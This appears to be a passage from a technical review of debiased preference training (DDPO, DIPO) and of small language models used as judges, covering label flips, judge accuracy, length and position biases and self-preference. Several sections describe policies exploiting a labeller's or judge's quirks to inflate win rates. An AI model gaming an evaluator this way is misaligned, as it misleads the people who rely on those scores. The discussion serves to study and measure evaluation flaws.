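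**Clipping.** Xia and colleagues assume that all weights already lie within the clipping range, so clipping never changes them. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small shifts compound. If a policy makes each token 5% more likely than the generating model did, the ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer is about 130 after 100 tokens and 17,000 after 200. When clipping does change the weights, it reintroduces bias. In the cheerful-offer example, a range of 0.5 to 1.5 would change the ratios from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.5 and 0.5. The estimated bias would then average 5 points instead of 8, leaving 3 points in the objective that the policy could exploit. Clipping also reduces the weights most for the answers that the policy has moved towards most, which is where a labeller's quirks accumulate. Xu and colleagues also clip their ratios.

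The weights are also necessary. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge's errors can cancel on one set of comparisons and reappear on another. Suppose a judge overrates the cheerful offer by 20 points in casual chat and underrates it by 20 points in technical answers. On an even mixture, its errors average to zero. If four-fifths of the new pairs come from casual chat, it overrates the offer by 12 points on average. A correction measured once on the original mixture would miss this, and only accurate weights can adjust it for the new one. Du and colleagues prefer to estimate the judge's deviation together with the human reward, and to choose pairs that help distinguish the two.

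### Whose preferences the correction recovers

The formulas above treat $Z$ as the truth, but the algebra doesn't require $Z$ to come from a person. If a stronger language model provides the "human" labels, $g$ becomes that model's preference function. The proofs still hold, and DDPO and DIPO recover what that model prefers. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that models such as gpt-4o-mini stand in for people in several of their experiments. If the stand-in picks the cheerful offer 60% of the time, a perfect correction lowers the labeller's preference from 70% to 60%. People pick it only 50% of the time, but a judge that is the same model as the stand-in will count the extra 10 points as quality.

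## Training experiments: what the debiased methods achieved and which model judged them

To test DDPO and DIPO, Xia and colleagues took preference pairs whose labels they treated as correct and reversed 40% of the labels at random, to imitate a poor AI labeller. They then restored the correct label on a random 20% of the pairs, to imitate a small budget for human labels, and measured how much of the damage each method undid. The tasks were continuing a film review in a positive tone, summarising a forum post and answering a single message from a user. They used small policies, a 125-million-parameter model for the reviews and Qwen2.5-1.5B for the other two tasks.

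Each experiment includes a naive policy, which treats all the labels as equally reliable, and an oracle policy, which learns from the correct label on every pair. The debiased policy should land somewhere between them. A convenient summary is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\frac{\text{debiased win rate} - \text{naive win rate}}{\text{oracle win rate} - \text{naive win rate}}$$

At 0% the correction achieved nothing, and at 100% it did as well as a full set of correct labels.

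### Who labelled and who judged

The source of the "correct" labels changes from one experiment to the next, and so does the judge.

| Experiment | Source of correct labels | Source of poor labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both methods | gpt-4o-mini | Random flips | A sentiment classifier |
| Summaries and dialogue, DDPO | People | Random flips | gpt-4o-mini |
| Summaries and dialogue, DIPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Random flips | Qwen3-1.7B |
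| Two-model test, DDPO | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B |
| Two-model test on summaries, DIPO | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b |

People supplied the labels only in the DDPO experiments on summaries and dialogue. DIPO trains on newly generated answers, so a language model has to label them. In the last three rows, the judge is the same model whose preferences the correction was supposed to recover. People judged none of the results in these experiments.

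Xia and colleagues describe the stand-ins for human labellers as "strong LLM evaluators", but Qwen3-1.7B is barely larger than the policy it labels for. The same model can also represent people in one row and be the poor labeller in another. Qwen3-1.7B represents people in the third row, but in the fourth it is the poor labeller whose mistakes Qwen3-30B corrects. The two models agreed on 62.43% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the fifth row, Qwen3-30B is the poor labeller and gpt-oss-20b, which agreed with it on 78.07% of pairs, is the reliable one. Xia and colleagues explain this last change by saying that Qwen3-1.7B had, surprisingly, produced high-quality labels.

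### DDPO

The film reviews give the clearest result. Against the reference policy, naive DPO won 83.9% of comparisons, DDPO 93.3% and the oracle 96.1%, so DDPO closed 77% of the gap between naive DPO and the oracle. With 5,000 test prompts, random variation in which prompts were chosen moves each figure by about half a point at most. The average sentiment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show a similar pattern, with 0.885 for naive DPO, 0.975 for DDPO and 0.988 for the oracle. The judge had no part in labelling, and the task leaves little room for taste because the only goal is a positive review. A policy could still earn a high score with positive-sounding nonsense, which the classifier would not detect.

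In the other tests, DDPO closed roughly 53% to 111% of the gap. A figure above 100% means that DDPO beat the oracle, even though it was trained on the same pairs with worse labels. This could be due to chance. Where people supplied the labels and gpt-4o-mini judged, it could also be because the policy that best fits people's preferences may not be the one gpt-4o-mini rates highest, so the oracle's score is not an upper limit under that judge.

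### DIPO

DIPO did worse by this measure, closing about 12% to 46% of the gap. The table gives win rates on dialogue and summaries. Qwen3-1.7B both supplied the correct labels and acted as judge for dialogue, and gpt-oss-20b did both for summaries. A higher temperature means more random sampling.

| Policy | Dialogue, temp. 0.1 | Dialogue, temp. 0.7 | Summaries, temp. 0.1 | Summaries, temp. 1.0 |
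|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 48.6% | 52.8% | 55.6% | 30.3% |
| Naive IPO | 57.2% | 57.4% | 77.6% | 65.5% |
| Sampled IPO | 60.1% | 60.0% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| DIPO | 60.3% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 67.8% |
| DIPO+ | 60.5% | 61.3% | 82.4% | 73.1% |
| Oracle IPO | 64.8% | 69.2% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| **Share of gap closed by DIPO** | **41%** | **12%** | **21%** | **13%** |

The opponents are answers from the datasets, as described in the captions. The opponent is described in the text as the reference policy, but that can't be right, because the reference policy scores 30.3% and would score about 50% against itself.

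DIPO beats naive IPO in all four columns, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. This is some evidence of a real effect, but Xia and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, and they give the number of test prompts only for the film reviews. If the comparisons were independent, a difference of 1.4 points would need about 10,000 prompts to reach two standard errors. Results also vary between training runs. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained policies of the same size with several methods, three times each, and scored them on 2,000 prompts. The standard deviation of the win rate across the three runs was between 0.2 and 2.9 points, depending on the method and the share of bad labels. Most of DIPO's advantages are within that range.

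Sampled IPO, which does not correct for label bias, beat DIPO in four of the six summary and dialogue results. These were the two higher-temperature results in the table and both summary results with Qwen3-1.7B as judge. Nothing in DIPO's theory predicts these losses.

The drift penalty may be part of the explanation. As the previous section showed, the printed formula for Sampled IPO halves its effective penalty, and DIPO+ also trains with half of DIPO's. A smaller penalty should matter most at high temperature, since at low temperature even a policy that spreads its probability over many answers mostly gives the most likely one. The table is consistent with this, as Sampled IPO trails DIPO slightly at temperature 0.1 but leads it by 1.2 and 6.7 points at the higher temperatures, where DIPO+ also gains more over DIPO. Running plain IPO with a smaller $\beta$ would test the idea directly.

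### What a random flip does to a preference

Random flips make the drift penalty matter even more. Let $g$ be the probability that the source of the correct labels prefers the first answer, and suppose that each label is reversed with probability $p$. The first answer then gets the label in two ways: it won and the label stayed, or it lost and the label flipped. Together these give

$$(1-p)\,g + p\,(1-g) = p + (1-2p)\,g$$

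At $p = 0.4$ this is $0.4 + 0.2g$. A 90% preference becomes 58%, a 70% preference becomes 54%, and 50% stays at 50%. Preferences shrink towards indifference without changing direction.

A win rate is an average of such probabilities, so it shrinks in the same way. If $W$ is the win rate under correct labels, naive IPO on fully noisy labels maximises

$$0.4 + 0.2\,W - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; 0.4 + 0.2\,\big(W - 5\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

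The constants do not affect which policy is best. With unlimited data, training on labels with 40% random flips is therefore the same as training on correct labels with a drift penalty five times as large. Restoring a fifth of the labels leaves 32% of them wrong, and the factor falls to $1/(1 - 0.64)$, or about 2.8. A developer who knew the flip rate could cancel this factor by dividing $\beta$ by 2.8, without knowing which labels were wrong.

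DPO has an equally simple remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out under the name robust DPO. With $\epsilon$ as the flip rate and $\ell(a,b)$ as the DPO loss when $a$ is the preferred answer, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

At a 40% flip rate, this is three times the loss with the recorded label minus twice the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the flips, the terms from wrong labels cancel, leaving the loss on correct labels. The method needs only an estimate of the flip rate, whereas DDPO needs trusted labels for a fifth of the data. The same guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, so 40% is a severe test of how much noise the method can handle, although the errors are of a simple kind.

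With limited data, knowing the flip rate helps less than the algebra suggests, because the flips also add noise. Luo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a standard preference dataset and had a separate reward model compare each resulting policy with DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the flips caused no loss. Ordinary DPO scored 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% at the three flip rates. Robust DPO, given the true flip rate, recovered part of the loss, scoring 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%. Their own method, which gives less weight to labels that contradict the partly trained policy, scored 53–55% at all three rates without using trusted labels in training. Any test of DDPO on random flips should include a competing method of this kind.

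### Why flips do not test taste

Random symmetric label flips are a common assumption in this literature. *ROPO* (2024), another method for noisy preferences, adopts them as the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. They represent a tired annotator's occasional misclicks reasonably well, but they represent a language model's consistent preferences poorly.

For example, people are indifferent to the cheerful offer of further help from the earlier sections, so $g$ is 50%. Random flips leave it at 50%, and the policy learns nothing about the offer. A labeller that picks the offer 70% of the time teaches the policy a preference that people don't have, and lowering $\beta$ only makes the policy follow it further. Random flips therefore cannot reproduce self-preference, a bias towards length or flattery, or any other systematic bias.

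Luo and colleagues ran simulations that separate the two kinds of error. They gave a simple linear model a known direction of preference, then flipped labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to that preference. The angle between the learned direction and the true one measures how far the model has learned the wrong taste. These are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%:

| Method | Angle error, random flips | Angle error, feature-dependent flips |
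|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Under random label flips, robust DPO cut the overall error, which covers both the strength and the direction of the preference, from 0.63 to 0.41. It did not change the error in direction, measured as an angle. The paper's own method hardly improved the direction either, even though it can reverse individual labels. It relies on labels that contradict the fitted model, but when a bias is consistent and the model has learned it, the biased labels agree with the model.

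DDPO and DIPO should do better when labelling errors are systematic, because they compare AI labels with trusted ones without assuming any pattern of errors. The random-flip experiments cannot test this, and only the two-model tests contain real disagreements between labellers, which are likely to be partly systematic. In the test with gpt-oss-20b, DIPO closed 21% of the gap at low temperature and 13% at high temperature.

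### The baseline with trusted labels only

None of the experiments by Xia and colleagues includes a policy trained on the 20% of trusted labels alone, so a reader cannot tell whether the AI labels contributed anything after the correction. The omission matters because, as estimated earlier, the trusted labels alone might have given a less noisy gradient than DDPO's.

Pham and colleagues included this baseline in their experiments with image generators. They had human labels for 1,250 pairs and used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to label another 3,750. The model agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs, and no labels were artificially flipped to add errors. The scores below come from PickScore, a reward model that was trained on people's choices between images and was not used for the labelling.

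| Labels | SD1.5, FiFA data | SDXL, FiFA data | SD1.5, HPDv2 data | SDXL, HPDv2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human + 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

The corrected method beats the human-only baseline in every column. The FiFA results for SDXL, the larger of the two generators, are the most persuasive because 1,250 human labels left a clear gap and corrected AI labels closed nearly all of it. On HPDv2, there was hardly any gap to close, since quadrupling the human labels changed the score by 0.05 or less.

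A second set of runs used labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text model that agreed with people only about half of the time. Labels that poor should add nothing to the human ones, and in three of the four columns the corrected scores were no higher than those from human labels alone (22.57, 21.60 and 22.44, against 22.57, 21.61 and 22.48). But with SD1.5 on FiFA, the corrected score was 21.90, almost the same as with Qwen2.5-VL's much better labels, so the gain in that column probably did not come from information in the AI labels.

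Pham and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare SDXL images for 200 prompts. On general preference and visual appeal, it favoured the corrected policy in about 57% of cases and the policy trained on 5,000 human labels in 27–31%, and the rest were ties. PickScore had rated such policies equally. Gemini is an independent judge here, but it may share biases with the labeller that people don't have. Human judgements of the same images would show whether people agree with it.

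### When the label source is the right judge

Xia and colleagues justify using Qwen3-1.7B as both labeller and judge by consistency with how the data were generated. This justification holds for the question of whether a method can recover a set of preferences from noisy labels, which their simulation tests. If those preferences are Qwen3-1.7B's, then Qwen3-1.7B is the best judge of success. A different judge would mark a policy down for learning its labels faithfully. Even if a rule that always prefers the longer answer supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment would still show whether DIPO can recover the original preferences despite the flipped labels.

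The argument does not extend to agreement with people. In the cheerful-offer example, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ produced a policy that makes the offer in 88% of its answers. Flipping 40% of the labels raises the effective penalty to 0.5 and lowers the share of answers with the offer to 60%.

| Policy | Answers with the offer | Win rate, shared judge | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 88% | 57.6% | 50% |
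| Naive | 60% | 52.0% | 50% |

A method that removed all the effects of the flips would gain 5.6 points when scored by the shared judge and none when scored by people. It would close the whole gap by restoring the labeller's quirk to full strength. Evaluator bias grows as the correction becomes more successful, so a shared judge can exaggerate the differences between methods as well as their absolute scores.

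Xia and colleagues report in their abstract that performance was close to that of an oracle "trained on fully human-labeled data". For DDPO on summaries and dialogue, the oracle did learn from human labels, but a model judged it. For DIPO on the same tasks, the oracle learned from Qwen3-1.7B's labels. DDPO's 53–111% and DIPO's 12–46% also can't be compared directly, because they come from different label sources and different judges. Scoring DIPO's policies with gpt-4o-mini as well would have cost little and put both methods on the same scale.

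### RLearner-LLM and a check with another judge

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, list the same circularity as a limitation of their own work. They trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. To build preference pairs, they scored candidate explanations with two models. A small DeBERTa model estimated whether each explanation logically implies the correct answer, a task known as natural language inference (NLI), and a 7-billion-parameter model rated each explanation from 1 to 5. They trained with DPO on these pairs, then reported the trained policies' NLI scores using the same DeBERTa model.

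By that measure the policies improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. The largest relative gain, for LLaMA-2-13B on one of the biology sets, was from 0.05 to 0.36. As an outside check, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of explanations for 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders:

| Comparison | GPT-4o-mini's verdicts |
|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B against its own starting model | 95 to 5 for the trained model |
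| Earlier trained LLaMA-2 against its own starting model | 69 to 31 for the starting model |
| Trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4o-mini | 95 to 5 for GPT-4o-mini |

The first row does not confirm the NLI gains, although it appears to. Qwen3-8B's NLI score improved least of all the models and fell in three of the five subjects, so GPT-4o-mini must have been responding mainly to something else. In the second row, the two measures disagree. On one biology set, the earlier LLaMA-2 policy raised the NLI score from 0.06 to 0.29, but GPT-4o-mini still preferred the starting model.

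Bao and colleagues treat the first verdict as evidence for their method and attribute the other two to the judge's bias towards longer answers. That explanation may be right, but the test doesn't control for length, and in the third row GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own text. The result would be the same if GPT-4o-mini had written better explanations.

Their ablations provide stronger evidence against circularity than the outside judge does. The earlier LLaMA-2 policy learned only from the 1-to-5 ratings, so DeBERTa had no part in its labels. On the two biology sets, it still achieved 89% and 74% of the NLI gain of the final version, which used both scores. Most of that gain therefore cannot come from training on DeBERTa's own scores, but it could still come from a quirk in how DeBERTa scores explanations. The trained policy took about 6 seconds per answer, compared with 20 for the starting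 model, which suggests that its explanations were much shorter. Bao and colleagues warn that NLI scores favour short snippets that repeat the answer.

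## Benchmark tests: how accurately small models judge

Qwen3-1.7B supplied both the training labels and the verdicts in some of the DIPO experiments. A small judge like this takes little compute to run, which matters when it is used at every training step. Researchers test the accuracy of such judges by giving them pairs of answers with a known winner, where guessing would score 50%. The winner is known either because people chose it or because someone can check which answer is correct.

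### Accuracy on pairs with a known winner

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on the same 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets. Nine of the datasets record human preferences, and these include the forum summaries and dialogues that Xia and colleagues used for DDPO. Within the Qwen3.5 family, agreement with the recorded labels rose with size, from 47.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 59.3% at 2 billion, 63.8% at 4 billion and 66.7% at 9 billion. Unreadable verdicts counted as errors, which may be why the smallest model did worse than guessing. The largest judge, Kimi-K3, scored 72.7%, only 6 points more than the 9-billion-parameter model, though it has about 300 times as many parameters.

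Frontier models also predict human votes imperfectly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. Excluding ties, its judgments matched the visitors' votes 68.34% of the time. Individual votes are noisy, so no judge could match them all.

Judges score higher when one answer is demonstrably right. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports tests of candidate judges for the models' preference training. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, which uses questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and 76.5% on the broader RewardBench 2. The same model scored 71.6% on Cao and colleagues' pairs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.1%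 on JudgeBench and 65.5% on RewardBench 2.

Small models can look very capable when they grade single answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B agreed with an oracle on 84–86% of answers from eight benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B on about 88%. But these figures have a different baseline, because a judge that accepted every answer would also do well if most of the answers were correct.

Accuracy on pairs depends heavily on their difficulty. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on the original RewardBench, showing them each pair in both orders. The table gives the models' accuracy without and with written reasoning before the verdict.

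| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64% / 83% | 45% / 47% | 48% / 48% | 52% / 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% / 93% | 47% / 60% | 72% / 72% | 66% / 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 96% | 60% / 79% | 84% / 88% | 77% / 96% |

Qwen3-1.7B is a good judge of ordinary chat pairs but, without reasoning, does slightly worse than chance on hard ones. Accuracy also depends on how researchers extract the verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares written verdicts, the model's output probabilities and a classifier trained on its internal activity. On one set of grading criteria, judges built from Qwen3-1.7B scored between 52% and 90%, depending on the method and on fine-tuning, while those built from Qwen3-8B scored between 85% and 91%.

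### Order, length and consistency

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to test whether a judge's errors follow a pattern, which an accuracy figure does not show. They added one of twelve kinds of misleading cue to pairs of answers with human labels. For length, a language model shortened the better answer and padded the worse one, changing the content as little as possible. For position, the researchers moved the better answer from first place to second. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

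The last two columns below use all twelve cues and also count verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, is the point of comparison.

| Judge | Correct verdicts lost to length | Correct verdicts lost to position | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 46% | 76% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 30% | 72% | 61% |
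| Selene-1-Mini 8B (fine-tuned judge) | 24% | 15% | 75% | 61% |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned judge) | 51% | 31% | 66% | 46% |
| JudgeLM-7B (fine-tuned judge) | 59% | 32% | 53% | 43% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11% | 10% | 84% | 82% |

The accuracy without cues overstates how well Qwen3-8B judges, because two of the twelve test sets always put the better answer first and this model tends to favour the first answer. On the other ten sets its accuracy was about 73%, against 85% for Claude. Most of the sets also leave out pairs on which Gemini-2.5-Pro disagreed with the human label, which removes many contested pairs. On one set without that filter, Qwen3-8B scored 66% and Claude 74% before the researchers added the cue. Those numbers are close to what Cao and colleagues found.

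Reasoning reduces the effect of padding but does not remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse answer, Qwen3-4B's consistency was 74% without reasoning and 83% with it.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels and measures only whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders and should prefer the same answer each time. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

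| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

A change from a win to a tie also counts as inconsistent. Different people judged the two orders in the human row, so it measures disagreement between people and is not strictly comparable with the other rows. Larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3-4B was more consistent than both GPT-5-Chat and its 30-billion-parameter relative, while the older Qwen2.5-7B was inconsistent on 82% of the hard pairs.

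SAGE also checks for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Across thirteen models, those that were more inconsistent on SAGE also tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.89). But a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, so the test cannot detect a consistent label bias.

### What random errors do to a win rate

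Suppose that a judge is right with probability $a$ on every pair, whatever the answers look like. Its errors shrink a win rate just as the random label flips in the previous section did, with $1-a$ as the flip rate. If the policy truly wins a share $W$ of its comparisons, the reported win rate is

$$(1-a) + (2a-1)\,W$$

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B agreed with Qwen3-30B at a rate of $a = 0.6243$. With this value, the formula becomes $0.3757 + 0.2486\,W$, so a true win rate of 70% is reported as 55%. The highest possible reported rate is 62.43%, for a policy that wins every comparison. A true improvement of 10 points appears as 2.5 points, so detecting it takes about 16 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

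Real judges do not make errors this evenly. In Xu and Sun's data, human voters preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from 2023, in 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters on 72.05% of them, less often than a judge that always picked GPT-4-1106-Preview would have. If GPT-5.2's errors were random, it would have reported a win rate of about 61% for GPT-4-1106-Preview, and its verdicts would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the votes. Xu and Sun found a correlation of only 0.18. Combined with the 76.0% win rate and 72.05% agreement, that implies GPT-5.2 reported a win rate of about 81%.

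GPT-5.2 therefore overstated the win rate by about 5 points, whereas random errors would have understated it by 15. By the same arithmetic, it reversed about 15% of GPT-4-1106-Preview's wins and 68% of its losses. Both models come from OpenAI, but these figures don't establish whether that explains the errors. GPT-4-1106-Preview may write in a style that language models rate more highly than voters do.

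There is broader evidence that judges differ in their preferences as well as in how noisy their judgments are. Cao and colleagues asked judges which of two answers had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, warmth or correctness. With the two smallest models excluded, judges that had picked different winners still agreed on 86% of the attributes on which both gave a stable answer. The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute, and found that the weights differed considerably between judges but were nearly the same when re-estimated on another half of the data. A policy can learn such stable weights from a judge's labels.

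The two smallest models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose the second answer about 80% of the time in these attribute comparisons, even after the researchers swapped the answers. This bias cancels out of a win rate if the policy's answer appears equally often in each position, but it means that few verdicts depend on the text.

### A win rate above the ceiling

In the dialogue experiment at temperature 0.7, Qwen3-1.7B gave the oracle policy a win rate of 69.18%. Under the random-error formula with $a = 0.6243$, this would require a true win rate of 127%, which is impossible. Either the judge was right on more than 62.43% of these pairs, or its errors favoured the policy.

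The pairs used for the win rate may be easier to judge than those behind the 62.43% figure. For that figure, the same fine-tuned model wrote both answers in each pair, while the win rate compares the policy's answers with answers from the dataset, where differences in quality may be larger. The hard and easy versions of SAGE differ in roughly the same way, and Qwen3-4B was inconsistent three times as often on the hard one. Qwen3-1.7B itself was right on 86–93% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. If its errors were random, the reported win rate of 69% could reflect a true rate of 80% judged with 82% accuracy, or 90% judged with 74% accuracy, and would therefore understate how good the policy is. Xia and colleagues also restricted the win-rate test to answers of at most 32 tokens and mention no such limit for the pairs behind the 62.43%, so the two sets may differ in length as well.

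The oracle policy was trained on labels from Qwen3-1.7B, which was also the judge. Where that model's preferences differ consistently from Qwen3-30B's, the policy learned the difference and the judge then rewarded it. Such errors put no ceiling on the reported win rate. If the policy always produced a certain feature and the judge always chose responses with that feature, the reported win rate would be 100%, however often the judge was wrong by another standard. In that case, the reported figure may overstate how good the policy is.

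Separating these explanations requires a second judge's verdicts on the evaluation pairs. If Qwen3-30B or people had judged the same pairs, one could count how often Qwen3-1.7B reversed each of the policy's wins and losses. Roughly equal reversal rates would point to random errors on easier pairs, while a much higher rate for losses would point to a preference shared by the policy and Qwen3-1.7B. The published results give one agreement rate, for other pairs, and a win rate from one judge. Both explanations fit these results, and both may be partly true.

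The starting model's scores do not show how accurate the judges are either. Its win rate on dialogue at temperature 0.7 was 49.5% with gpt-4o-mini as judge, 50.7% with Qwen3-30B and 52.8% with Qwen3-1.7B. When the true win rate is 50%, the formula gives 50% at any level of accuracy, so even a judge that chose at random would have agreed closely with the others.

The ceiling also depends on whose preferences define a true win. The 62.43% is Qwen3-1.7B's rate of agreement with another language model, Qwen3-30B. If Qwen3-30B matched people 80% of the time and the two models' errors were independent, Qwen3-1.7B would match people 71% of the time. A reported win rate of 69% would then be possible, but only if people preferred the policy in 96% of comparisons.

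On summaries, Qwen3-1.7B gave its oracle policy a score of 85.28% at low temperature. If the judge's errors were random, it would have to be right at least that often to produce this score. Xia and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with gpt-oss-20b or with people on this task.

### What fine-tuning a small judge gains

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to judge, using 100,000 judgements by GPT-4. Before training, the 13-billion-parameter model failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of the validation questions, with ties allowed as a third verdict. In a small trial, showing the model each training pair in both orders raised its consistency from 73% to 79%.

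The gains shrank outside the training setting. On another group's test set with human labels, the same judge agreed with people 65% of the time, close to GPT-4's 66%. When Zhu and colleagues gave reference solutions at test time to a judge trained without them, its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 76% to 73%, although a reference should make judging easier. A judge trained with references reached 80%. On JudgeBiasBench's newer pairs, drawn from HelpSteer3, JudgeLM-7B was right only 53% of the time. It was trained on GPT-4's verdicts on answers from 2023 open models, and its skill seems not to have carried over to HelpSteer3's answers.

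Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models resist bias better than fine-tuned judges. But several of the fine-tuned judges are built on older models, which partly explains the difference. Feng and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing each judge with the model it was trained from. On the hard version of SAGE, five of six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models. M-Prometheus-7B was inconsistent on 53% of pairs, compared with 82% for its base model. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, which was inconsistent on 76% of pairs, compared with 69% for its base model. Feng and colleagues suspect that it picked up biases from its training data. All six were still less consistent than Qwen3-4B, which had not been fine-tuned as a judge, so choosing a newer base model improved consistency more than fine-tuning an old one.

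Better consistency did not guarantee resistance to misleading cues. Prometheus-7B was more consistent than its base model on SAGE, but on JudgeBiasBench it lost 42% of its correct verdicts across all twelve cues, more than any other judge.

With enough labels, fine-tuning can make a small judge as accurate as a very large one on data similar to its training data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 35,000 labelled pairs, which raised its agreement on unseen pairs from the same 17 datasets from 63.8% to 72.9%, slightly above the 72.7% that Kimi-K3 reached without fine-tuning. With only 256 labels per dataset, Qwen3.5-4B gained just 1.9 points, and two of the other three models they trained got slightly worse.

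Those tests do not show how well the trained judge would do on a dataset outside the 17, and its accuracy may not carry over, because the preferred answers differ in kind between datasets. The preferred answer tends to be the wordier one in Nectar, a collection of AI preferences, but the less wordy one in another of the 17, which takes its labels from benchmark results. A judge that learned its preference from one of these two datasets would apply the wrong preference to the other.

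## Tests on fixed answers: whether models favour their own text

A judge may consistently prefer its own writing. To test for this self-preference, researchers collect finished answers from several models, hide which model wrote each one and check whether each model favours its own. These tests involve no training on preference labels, so they cannot show directly how a judge treats a policy trained on its labels. But they can show which properties of a text sway a judge, and a policy could acquire some of these through training.

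### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that also contain human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary beside one from another source, in both orders, and asked separately which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones.

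Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries. Across many fine-tuned versions, the more confidently a model recognised its own summaries, the more confidently it preferred them, in a nearly linear relation. Models fine-tuned on other tasks, such as comparing lengths or counting vowels, showed the same relation. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that simple confounders do not explain the link. But recognition and preference were both measured by confidence, and fine-tuning for recognition also made the models' verdicts more extreme, which may account for part of the pattern.

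Later tests found recognition to be weaker. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of the ten models scored below 90% at saying whether a text was their own, a score they could have reached by always answering no. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models asked to identify their own answer picked the one they thought best, whoever had written it. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found the same habit in tests of up to 21 models. If a judge takes good writing for its own, its recognition and preference will be correlated, but because the preference causes the apparent recognition. St. Amand and colleagues also found that training a model to recognise its text can increase its preference for that text when it judges answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests. Recognition can therefore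 contribute to self-preference, though models without such training may recognise their own text too poorly for this to matter.

### Predictability

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that needs no recognition: judges favour text that they find easy to predict, and a model's own text is especially easy for it to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens and a judge that gives each token the probability $p_J$,

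$$\text{perplexity}_J(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_J(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the judge was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

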